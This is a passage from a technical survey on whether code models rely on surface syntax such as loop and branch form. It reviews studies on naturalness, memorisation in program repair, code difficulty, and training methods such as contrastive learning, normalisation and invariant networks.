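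The standard was strict, since a developer who only "weakly agreed" that a rewrite made the code less readable counted as calling it unnatural. Agreement among the developers was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A bigger problem here is that the criteria include readability, so the ratings can't separate rare code from code that is hard to read.

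Le-Cong and colleagues then tested seven repair tools, first with all the rewrites and then with only the natural ones. The tools lost between 9.0% and 35.6% of their correct fixes with all the rewrites, and between 1.5% and 29.7% with only the natural ones. Unnatural code therefore explains most of InCoder's loss, which fell from 9.0% to 1.5%, but almost none of RepairLLaMA's, which barely changed (23.2% to 23.1%).

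Unnatural rewrites made up 19.5% of all rewrites and caused 24.6% of the changed outcomes, which the paper calls false alarms, so an unnatural rewrite changed the outcome about 1.35 times as often as a natural one. Most of this evidence comes from renaming. Natural statement rewrites were available for only 18 bugs and changed the outcome for two to eight of them, depending on the tool. Eighteen bugs are too few to tell whether natural-looking loop or branch edits change outcomes less often than unnatural ones.

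Another approach is to measure how improbable a language model finds the code. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

H(c) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here c is a piece of code with n tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Predictable code has a low H.

In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues used this kind of measure to study why programmers write `i = i + 1` and hardly ever `i = 1 + i`. They trained language models on popular Java projects, then rewrote expressions in other projects without changing their meaning. The models generally assigned lower probability to the rewritten expressions than to the originals, and people recruited online also tended to prefer the more probable version.

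The study suggests why almost any rewrite might make code less typical, although it did not rewrite loops. A programmer who chose a `for` loop probably did so because it is the usual form for that job, so a `while` loop in the same place would be unusual, even though `while` loops are common in general.

Improbability under a language model only roughly matches developers' judgements of whether a variant is natural. In the repair study, the variant's cross-entropy alone was useless for predicting developers' ratings, because it mostly reflected how predictable the original code had been. Le-Cong and colleagues therefore used the relative change, (H(variant) − H(original)) / H(original). With the best of four language models, a randomly chosen unnatural variant scored higher than a randomly chosen natural one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

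If unfamiliarity lowers accuracy, a rewrite that makes code more typical should raise it, and some rewrites did help. After natural rewrites, RepairLLaMA did better on 27 bugs and worse on 35. In one case, InCoder fixed a bug only after the variable `ctxt` became `context`, which is probably the more familiar name. After another rewrite split a long condition into two statements, RepairLLaMA produced a patch that passed the tests. The new code was simpler rather than more usual, so this case fits the difficulty explanation better.

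A proper control would use rewrites that change the model's surprise by different amounts, including some that lower it. If unfamiliar syntax is the cause, accuracy should fall as surprise rises, and rewriting an odd loop as an ordinary one should improve accuracy. The repair study compared surprise with developers' ratings but not with the size of the drop in performance.

### Programs the model has seen before

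Benchmark programs and their solutions are often public, so they may be in a model's training data. The model could then recall the right answer, and rewriting the program might make it harder to recognise. In that case, the score on the original is inflated, and the variant's score is a better guide to how the model handles new code.

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*. They gave seven language models buggy Java methods from Defects4J, which is old and widely copied. They also gave three of the models bugs from GitBug-Java, all dating from January to October 2023.

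They used nine rewrites and applied each one wherever it fitted, so a single variant could contain all of them:

- three kinds of renaming, for functions, parameters and local variables
- for-to-while loop exchange
- the branch swap
- turning an else-if into an if nested inside the else block
- swapping the two sides of `==`, and of comparisons such as `a > b`
- writing `i++` as `i += 1`

They chose these nine from the rewrites in the naturalness study and describe them all as highly rated. This is surprising for the branch swap, which that study used as an example of unnatural code.

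Each model received the method, its documentation, a failing test and the error trace, with instructions to reason about the cause before writing a fix. It tried every original ten times and every variant ten times. The three commercial models offered five patches in each attempt and the open models one, and an attempt succeeded if any patch passed all the tests. The results cover only bugs that the model fixed at least once in their original form:

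| Model | Bugs | Success on originals | Success on variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defects4J** | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
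| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |
| **GitBug-Java** | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% | −8.7 |

All seven drops on Defects4J are statistically significant, but none of the changes on GitBug-Java are. Some individual bugs showed extreme changes. For example, Claude fixed one Jsoup bug in all ten attempts on the original code and in none of the ten on the variant, which chance can't plausibly explain.

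The way bugs were selected exaggerates the weaker models' drops. A bug counted only if the model fixed its original form at least once, but the rewritten form didn't have to meet this condition. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing any bug, rewritten or not. In ten attempts it would fix about 40% of the bugs at least once, and its average success rate on the originals of those bugs would be 12.5%. Its rate on the variants would be 5%, so the rewrites would seem to lower its success rate by 7.5 points even though they had no effect. StarCoder2's fall from 13.9% to 6.1% looks similar. The bias should be small for Claude, which fixed most of its selected bugs in nearly every attempt.

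The contrast between the two benchmarks is consistent with memorisation, at least for Claude and GPT-4o. But GPT-4o mini lost more on the newer bugs than on the old ones, and the samples are small. By a rough estimate, random variation between attempts gives a margin of about 5 points for Claude on GitBug-Java and about 7 for GPT-4o, so a drop like the one on Defects4J could easily have gone unnoticed. The models may also have seen the newer bugs in training, because the training data of all three ran until October or November 2023.

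De Koning and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation within Defects4J. For the four open models, they measured the average negative log-likelihood of the original file containing each bug. A low value means that the file is familiar to the model. They sorted the bugs into five groups by this value, and the average drop was largest in the most familiar group for every model. Gemma 2 had especially low values for the Lang and Math projects, and its drop on them was also large.

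Within the more familiar half of the bugs, lower surprise went with larger drops. The rank correlations, which exclude the less familiar half, were 0.30 for Gemma 2, 0.17 for Llama 3.1, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.40 for StarCoder2, though the StarCoder2 result was not significant. In the least familiar group, the drops grew again for three of the four models, which the paper attributes to general uncertainty about unfamiliar code.

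The link to familiarity is evidence for memorisation, but it could have other causes. Conventional code has low surprise even if the model has never seen that particular file, and rewriting makes it less conventional. A model may also fix familiar bugs more often before the rewrite, so its success rate has further to fall. The surprise measurements cover only the open models and the comparison with newer bugs covers only the commercial ones, so there is no model with both kinds of evidence. De Koning and colleagues describe low surprise as a supporting signal, not as proof.

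The study gives little evidence about the separate effects of rewriting loops and branches. Nesting an else-if was associated with larger drops for Claude and GPT-4o, while loop exchange by itself was associated with larger drops only for Mistral (p = 0.04). Swapping branches was associated with larger drops only for Gemma 2, and only in combination with other edits. Nine rewrites give up to 129 combinations of one, two or three, so about six per model could cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Methods with else-if chains may also differ from other methods in ways that make models' answers more likely to change.

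A cleaner test would use programs the model cannot have seen, such as ones written after its training ended. If the drop appears on old programs but not on comparable new ones, memorisation is the likely cause. Better still, researchers could train a model on a random half of a set of programs and compare the drops on the two halves. Mahmud and colleagues tested coding agents on public repositories, so memorisation may also have affected their results.

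### Code that is harder to follow

Two programs can behave identically but take different numbers of steps to trace. On the list [1, 2, 3, 4], the index in the while version of `sum_even` adds one assignment, five comparisons and four increments. Suppose a model does trace the code but gets one step in 200 wrong. Those ten extra steps would lower its accuracy by about 5%, as much as the larger losses in the more reliable output prediction tests. The model would look dependent on syntax even though it traced both programs.

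The harder-code explanation predicts a smaller effect in Java and C, where a counting for loop already has an index and an update, and loop exchange only moves them. It therefore can't easily explain why loop exchange in Java changed half of the method names that code2vec predicted, especially since code2vec does not trace programs. For language models, the explanation fits Lam and colleagues' finding that reasoning models kept their accuracy on edited programs but wrote more before answering.

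Experiments on people offer an independent measure of difficulty. In *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson asked 220 professional programmers to work out what short programs would print. Many of the programs used different ways of checking whether a number lay in one of several ranges. `for` loops were significantly harder than `if` statements. Loops that counted down took slightly longer than loops that counted up, and loops with unusual bounds caused many more errors. Some negations made conditions harder but others did not, so swapping branches may sometimes make a program harder for people too. The study's comparison of control structures covered `for` loops and `if` statements, but not `while` loops.

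The ternary has received more attention because it is one of the "atoms of confusion", tiny patterns that lead programmers to misjudge what code does even though a clearer equivalent exists. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*. They tested candidate patterns in C on 73 people and found that the ternary confused them significantly more than an if-else.

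In *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout and Aniche (2021) repeated the experiment with 132 computer science students. Six of 29 answers were wrong when the program used a ternary, compared with none of 27 when it used an if-else. This difference was not significant in the study's own test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 2% for a split this uneven, but the study compared 14 patterns, so one such result could be due to chance. When students saw both versions, 20 of 33 found the ternary more confusing and five found the if-else more confusing.

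A model that does worse after an if-else becomes a ternary may be making a mistake that people also make. If so, changing a ternary to an if-else should help. The ternary also shows that hard code can be common. Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, found millions of atoms of confusion in popular C and C++ projects such as the Linux kernel. Testing common but confusing patterns alongside rare but easy ones would help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. The two are hard to separate even in people, though, because the students who got ternaries wrong or doubted their answers were often unsure of the syntax.

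*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a language model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The human data came from *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024), in which 24 participants read confusing and clean versions of short Java programs while researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity. For the model, the 2025 study calculated the perplexity of each token, which is one divided by the probability the model gave that token.

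Perplexity was higher in the confusing versions, particularly at the confusing spot. Higher perplexity was also associated with a stronger brain response among the confusing versions (a rank correlation of 0.47), but there was almost no correlation among the clean ones (0.05).

This result is weaker than a finding that models and people find the same code difficult, because perplexity measures how unexpected the text is, and the model never had to say what the programs did. People also show the same brain response when a sentence ends in an unexpected but plausible word. The study therefore mainly links people's surprise to the model's perplexity, which supports the unfamiliarity explanation at least as much as the difficulty one. The study's patterns include neither the ternary nor the loop exchange.

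A better comparison would give people and models the same pairs of programs and count the errors of both. Researchers can also hold the amount of work roughly constant. For `sum_even`, this loop is a useful intermediate version:

```python
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
```

An indexed `for` loop has the same index and lookup as the `while` version, but updates `i` automatically. If a model does equally badly on both, the index is probably the problem. If it fails only on the `while` version, the cause is either the loop's form or the manual update.

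It would also help to take programs that people originally wrote with `while` loops and convert those to `for` loops. The model should do better after the change if `while` loops are simply harder to follow, and worse if the harm comes from replacing whatever the programmer naturally chose. In the clone detection study by Xu and colleagues, changing `for` to `while` generally hurt more detectors than the reverse. This suggests that the new form matters, but `while` loops could be harder to follow or just less common.

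### What a drop can and cannot prove

A drop in accuracy shows that the model is less reliable on the rewritten form of the tested programs, provided that the rewrite is correct, the same programs are tested in both forms, and repeated runs rule out chance. That may be all someone choosing a tool to find security holes needs to know. The model's answers can also be said to depend on how the code is written, as long as that includes the code's length and difficulty.

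The stronger claim is that the model matches familiar patterns and doesn't work out what the program does. Supporting it would require a loss that persists on programs the model wasn't trained on, between forms that are about equally common and take about the same number of steps to trace. None of the loop and branch tests described so far meets all three conditions. A large drop in a small network like code2vec still makes the claim plausible, since nothing in the network's design lets it execute a program. For recent language models, a drop of a few points is compatible with any of the explanations.

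An unchanged answer is also inconclusive, because loop exchange leaves the names and most of the lines alone, so a model that has memorised a program may still recognise it. De Koning and colleagues found that renaming seldom hurt performance by itself but did more harm when combined with structural edits. This would be expected if models recognise a program from whichever clues are left, although the evidence for particular combinations is weak.

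A person's answer can also be a poor guide to what they understood. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) listened to 14 programmers reason aloud as they worked out the output of short programs. Some gave the right output without understanding the code, while others understood the confusing part but made a mistake elsewhere. The output alone could not reveal either, so the researchers doubted that correct answers are a sufficient measure of comprehension.

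Including faulty rewrites, as in the equivalence tests, would make a stable answer more informative here too. If a `while` version of `sum_even` starts at index 1, it skips the first number and returns 4 for [2, 3, 4] instead of 6. A model that still answers 6 hasn't followed the counter.

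## Training models to ignore how control flow is written

Researchers have tried to keep code models, such as bug detectors, from changing their answers when a loop changes form. They have altered the training data, the training objective, the model's input or the network itself. A remedy is of limited use if it works only on the rewrites used in training, because nobody can list every way of writing a program. It also shouldn't reduce accuracy on ordinary code by much.

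### Adding variants to the training data

Suppose a training set contains the `for` version of `sum_even` with the label "sum". Data augmentation uses loop exchange to add the `while` version with the same label. A model that had linked "sum" to `for` loops now gets an example wrong, so training pushes it towards features that both versions share. But the model could also learn a separate pattern for each form, in which case it would answer correctly on both and still fail on a do-while loop.

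*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* tested whether training on edited functions also helps when the test functions are edited differently. When the training and test functions had the same edit, the six classifiers recovered 69.0% of the lost accuracy on one dataset and 66.2% of the lost F1 on the other. When the edits differed, the losses grew by 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively.

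The study's design may exaggerate the second result. The paper's algorithm replaces the original functions in the training set with the edited ones. A classifier trained only on functions with random parameter names might struggle with ordinary names, no matter which edit was applied to the test functions, and training on a mixture of originals and variants could work better. The study also used no loop or branch edits. The fine-tuning by Maveli and colleagues did carry over to loop exchange, but their model may have learned only to answer "equivalent".

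Augmentation can also lower accuracy on ordinary code. Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, added edited variants of programs while training networks from scratch. F1 for naming JavaScript functions fell from 16.86 to 15.65, and accuracy at predicting variable types fell by about 1.5 points in each of two networks. They suggest that scores fell because the training programs no longer resembled the test programs. None of the edits changed loops, and one deleted lines, so loop exchange alone might reduce accuracy less.

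The number of variants is another problem. A method with ten loops has 1,024 combinations of `for` and `while`, before any other edit. Adversarial training looks for the variants the model handles worst and trains on those. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) does this with sequences of edits, but the search takes a lot of computation because it has to go through many sequences during training, and six possible edits already give 216 sequences of three edits.

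### Contrastive training

Contrastive training doesn't need labels. It works on the vector, or list of numbers, that a network computes for each program. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Code Retrieval and Summarization via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. A tool makes variants of each program in a large collection.
2. An encoder, the part of the network that reads the code, turns every variant into a vector.
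3. A loss function compares the vectors. It is low when variants of the same program have similar vectors and different programs have dissimilar ones.
4. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the loss.

Jain and colleagues use a common loss called InfoNCE:

L = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/t) / ( exp(q·k⁺/t) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/t) ) ]

Here q could be the vector of the `for` version of `sum_even`, k⁺ the vector of the `while` version, and each k⁻ the vector of an unrelated program. The product q·k measures similarity, and the temperature t controls how much small differences matter. With t = 0.1 and invented similarities, training might change the vectors like this:

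| Similarity of the `for` version to | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The `while` version | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A sorting function | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A test for prime numbers | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Loss | 0.35 | 0.003 |

Before training, the three exponentials are about 403, 148 and 20. The `while` version's share is 403/571, or 0.71, and −log 0.71 is about 0.35. The unrelated programs are needed because an encoder that gave every program the same vector would be perfectly invariant but useless.

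Jain and colleagues trained their method, ContraCode, on 1.8 million JavaScript functions, then tested whether the vectors could identify programs that solve the same problem. For the harder tests, they replaced one program in each pair with the most damaging of 4 or 16 randomly edited variants. Each score below is the percentage of comparisons in which a true pair ranked above an unrelated one, so guessing gives 50%.

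| Training | Unedited code | Worst of 4 variants | Worst of 16 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting hidden words | 74.0% | 25.8% | 4.5% |
| Contrastive | 75.7% | 65.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 79.4% | 37.8% | 10.1% |

Contrastive training made the vectors far more stable without lowering accuracy on unedited code. The combined method was the most accurate on unedited code but much less stable, so the best model for everyday use may not be the most robust. The test edits came from the same set as the training edits, which did not include loop exchange.

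*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* offers some evidence about loops and branches. It credits contrastive pretraining for UniXcoder's stability under the paper's four edits, but it doesn't compare UniXcoder with an otherwise identical model that lacks this training.

Because the comparison programs are unrelated, nothing in the example above trains the model to separate `sum_even` from a faulty `while` version that starts at index 1. Training might even pull the faulty version closer to `sum_even` along with the correct one, since their texts are nearly identical. ContraCode used more than 100,000 comparison programs at a time but did not seek out difficult ones. Adding faulty rewrites as programs to push away would address this problem.

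### Invariant Pretraining

The most relevant recent study of contrastive training is the one by He and colleagues from August 2026, whose checks for `continue` appeared in the section on rewrites. Their method, Invariant Pretraining, continues the training of existing encoders with six edits:

| Edit | Java, C and C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|
| `while` to `for` | Yes | No |
| `for` to `while` | Yes | No |
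| Branch swap | Yes | Yes |
| Variable names to random strings | Yes | Yes |
| `x++` to `x += 1` | Yes | No |
| `x += 1` to `x = x + 1` | Yes | Yes |

The training objective has two parts:

L = ½ [L_MLM(X) + L_MLM(X′)] + α L_SupCon

L_MLM measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens, 15% of the total, in the original programs X and in their variants X′. L_SupCon is a contrastive loss, and α, which He and colleagues set to 1, controls its weight. For a program i, the contrastive loss is

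−(1/|P(i)|) Σ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ].

The outer sum runs over P(i), the other versions of the same function in the batch, and the inner sum runs over every other program j. The z's are vectors and τ is the temperature. InfoNCE allows only one match, so if a batch held both a `while` version and a branch-swapped version of `sum_even`, the loss could treat one of them as unrelated and push it away. The new loss pulls all the versions together. He and colleagues also include pairs of identical programs with different tokens hidden, which give the model some easy matches.

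They trained four encoders, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on Java and Python functions. Each took about 20 hours on four high-end graphics processors. After further training for each task, the encoders had to find other solutions to the same programming problem, or identify which problem a program solved. For the robustness tests, He and colleagues applied all the edits available in each language on top of one another. GraphCodeBERT's search scores, out of 100, changed as follows:

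| Test programs | Original code | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 82.2 → 84.4 | 53.5 → 62.3 |
| Python | 86.1 → 86.7 | 65.9 → 73.9 |
| C++ | 58.8 → 59.2 | 30.3 → 33.7 |
| C and C++ (POJ104) | 84.1 → 90.7 | 58.6 → 67.3 |

Across the four encoders and four datasets, the median gain on rewritten code was 8.1 points for search and 3.6 for classification. Scores on ordinary code also rose in 15 of 16 comparisons on each task and fell by at most 0.3 points in the others.

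However, the training recovered a median of only 29.6% of the performance lost to rewriting in search, and 8.7% in classification. The improvement extended to C and C++, even though He and colleagues had rewritten no programs in those languages during this training. Because the edits were the same, this is evidence that the improvement transfers between languages, but not that it transfers to new kinds of rewrites. He and colleagues claim invariance only to this family of edits.

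The study has no separate score for loops. Its Python results exclude loop exchange because He and colleagues consider Python's `for` loops too different, although the iterator version by Mahmud and colleagues shows that the conversion is possible. Even without loop edits, CodeBERT's classification accuracy on Python fell from 98.9% to 63.3%. Random variable names may account for much of that drop. The method's largest classification gain, 19.2 points, came on the same programs.

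The contrastive loss seems to account for slightly less than half of the average improvement, although He and colleagues call it the main source. With the full method, CodeBERT gained an average of 7.1 points in search on rewritten code. Without the contrastive loss, it still gained about 3.9 points from predicting hidden tokens in the originals and variants. The effect of the contrastive loss varied and was largest on POJ104. Adding English descriptions made little difference on average.

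One of the Python edits can change what a program does. If `a` and `b` refer to the same list, `a += [2]` changes both, while `a = a + [2]` does not change `b`. The tool cannot distinguish lists from numbers, so He and colleagues rely on contest programs mostly using `+=` for arithmetic. They also trained each model only once, which makes differences of a point or less unreliable. They did not compare their method with simply adding variants to the data for the final task.

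### Converting programs to a standard form

If a tool converts every `for` loop to a `while` loop, in both the training data and the code users later submit, the two versions of a Java counting loop can reach the model as the same text. Let N be this conversion and T(p) the rewritten version of a program p. Whenever N(T(p)) = N(p), any model M that gives the same answer to the same input satisfies M(N(T(p))) = M(N(p)), without being trained to ignore the rewrite.

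*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) repeatedly applies edits from a list until none fits. The list has to be chosen so that this process ends. If it included both directions of a loop exchange, the tool would convert the same loop back and forth forever.

Compilers already perform a similar conversion. Before producing machine code, they translate a program into an intermediate representation, which is simpler and more uniform than source code. As *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (2026) explains, this step replaces loops and conditionals with explicit jumps. A C loop that adds the numbers below `n` becomes roughly this, whether it began as a `for` or a `while`:

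```text
      i = 0
test: if i >= n, go to done
      s = s + i
      i = i + 1
      go to test
done: ...
```

*Cross-Language Binary-Source Code Matching with Intermediate Representations* (2022) converts source code and compiled programs to LLVM IR before an encoder compares them.

The output is standard only if the compiler and its settings are fixed. *Forklift* (2024) notes that LLVM can produce different but equivalent versions of the same function at different optimisation levels. Without optimisation, the C compiler Clang may put a `for` loop's update in its own block, which preserves a trace of the original form. The two Python versions of `sum_even` would also still differ after conversion, because one fetches items from an iterator and the other looks them up by position.

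No conversion can merge all equivalent programs, because that would make it a perfect equivalence checker, which cannot exist. The guarantee therefore covers only the rewrites that a particular conversion merges.

Conversion also discards comments, layout and the programmer's choice of loop. According to *A Priori Loop Nest Normalization* (2024), a tool working from LLVM IR has to infer array shapes and the relations between loops again. However, *Accelerating Transfer-Learning-Based Autotuning with Predictive LLVM IR Performance Ranking* (2026) points out that function names survive in altered form and that the code still expresses how loops behave. How much accuracy a model loses depends on its task. Losing descriptive variable names would hurt a model that names functions more than one that looks for memory errors.

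Many code fragments won't compile without the rest of their project. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which describes a family of language models, avoided this problem by pairing self-contained contest solutions with their LLVM IR in the training data. A model trained on such pairs can later receive source code alone, but the two kinds of loop then look different again, so the guarantee no longer holds. Language models can also perform poorly on the representation itself. *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025) lists control flow and reasoning about execution among the areas that need improvement.

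### Learning to restore the usual form

A model can also learn to convert code to a standard form. *NatGen* (Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) rewrote functions from public projects into unusual forms and trained a model to restore the developer's version. The edits included loop exchange in both directions, the branch swap and turning an if-else into a ternary. The standard form here is whatever programmers normally write, so the output stays readable.

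The model, which started from CodeT5, restored about 70% of the functions exactly. The rate was above 75% for loop exchange, above 80% for the branch swap and only about 40% for renaming. Restoring a loop may not require much understanding, because `for (; P; )` is so rare that its shape alone reveals the edit. As described, the loop edit copies the update before every `break` as well as every `continue`, which is a mistake because a `for` loop skips the update on a `break`. A search that should stop with `i` at the match would leave `i` one too high.

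The training did not harm performance on unedited code. Exact matches when translating C# into Java rose from 66.0% to 67.3%, and most other results changed by less than a point. These scores don't measure whether the model became more stable on rewritten loops.

*SemRep* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to larger language models. It rewarded a model for writing any program that compiled and passed the same tests as the original, except an exact copy, then trained the model to carry out editing instructions. Because the model chose its own edits, it was less tied to a fixed list of rewrites than NatGen.

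They tested the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ on editing tasks after changing the documentation, syntax and formatting of the code. With the new method, the outcome stayed the same on 88.9% of the tasks, compared with 75.0% for a version that had spent the whole training budget on editing. These percentages fit a set of 108 tasks, which would mean that 12 outcomes changed with the new method and 27 without it. But the net drop in tasks solved was no smaller, at about four with the new method and three without it. Loop edits were not scored separately, and some outcomes might have changed on a second run of the unedited code.

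### Building invariance into the network

Training can make a model less likely to change its answer when code is rewritten, but cannot rule it out. Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, designed a network called SymC that is guaranteed to give the same answer after one kind of edit, reordering independent statements. For example, `x = 2; y = 4` does the same thing as `y = 4; x = 2`.

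SymC is a transformer, a network whose attention layers update each token's vector with a weighted mix of the others. An ordinary code model also receives each token's position in the program, so reordering changes its input. SymC restarts the position count at every statement and uses a dependence graph, which records which statements must come before others. Its attention layers calculate

A(e) = W_v e · softmax((W_k e)ᵀ(W_q e) + d),

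where e holds the token vectors, the W's are learned weights and d holds distances in the dependence graph. If a permitted reordering swaps two statements, the output vectors swap places but keep their values. This property is equivariance. The network then averages the vectors, and an average does not depend on order, so the answer is invariant.

Pei and colleagues describe such edits as a symmetry group, a set of edits that can be combined and undone. SymC's group does not include loop exchange, which replaces one kind of statement with another and may add tokens, so it is more than a reordering. Renaming could fit the framework, but inserting dead code could not, because deleting code is not always reversible. A group for loop exchange might be possible, but Pei and colleagues do not construct one.

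They did test loop exchange as an edit absent from training. These are F1 scores for naming Java methods, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Reordering statements | Loop exchange |
|---|---|---|
| SymC | 0.363 → 0.363 | 0.373 → 0.357 |
| Code Llama | 0.317 → 0.314 | 0.414 → 0.399 |
| GPT-4 | 0.303 → 0.307 | 0.310 → 0.308 |
| WizardCoder | 0.339 → 0.346 | 0.379 → 0.366 |
| code2seq | 0.241 → 0.234 | 0.283 → 0.299 |

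SymC never changed its answer after a reordering, while the other models changed theirs on 7% to 61% of methods. Under loop exchange, its score fell slightly more than Code Llama's and clearly more than GPT-4's, so the guarantee for reordering did not visibly protect it against loop edits. Pei and colleagues report that SymC outperformed code2seq by up to 30.8% on unseen edits, but this figure compares scores after editing, and SymC was already more accurate before the edits.

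Ordinary accuracy did not fall, even though SymC has only 68 million parameters. In a separate task on compiled programs, performance was much worse when the early layers were invariant than when they stayed equivariant until the end. SymC also needs a dependence graph for every program, and its conservative analysis treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so it misses some safe reorderings.

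### Tasks that depend on surface form

Some tools are meant to detect how code is written. A style checker should flag `for (; P; )` and accept the equivalent `while` loop, but an invariant model has to give the same output for both. Authorship attribution has the same problem. The case is less clear for predicting function names. Exchanging one loop form for another shouldn't change a function's name, but variable names are useful clues, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that renaming removes some of this information.

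One reply is to ask for invariance only where the right answer stays the same. He and colleagues make this argument and propose equivariance for tasks such as code generation:

g(T(x)) = M_T(g(x))

Here g is the model and M_T is the change its output should undergo when T changes the input. For example, if T renames `total` to `sum`, a model completing the function should use `sum`. Invariance is the special case in which M_T leaves the output unchanged.

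This is harder to apply to a general-purpose encoder, because it is trained before anyone has chosen the task. Contrastive training might remove details that a style checker needs. Predicting hidden tokens encourages the model to keep them, since it can't restore a missing `while` without keeping track of the loop's form. Invariant Pretraining uses both objectives. ContraCode's naming score rose slightly, from 16.86 to 17.24, despite all the renaming in its training. For a style checker, though, the safest choice is to train a separate model on the code as written.
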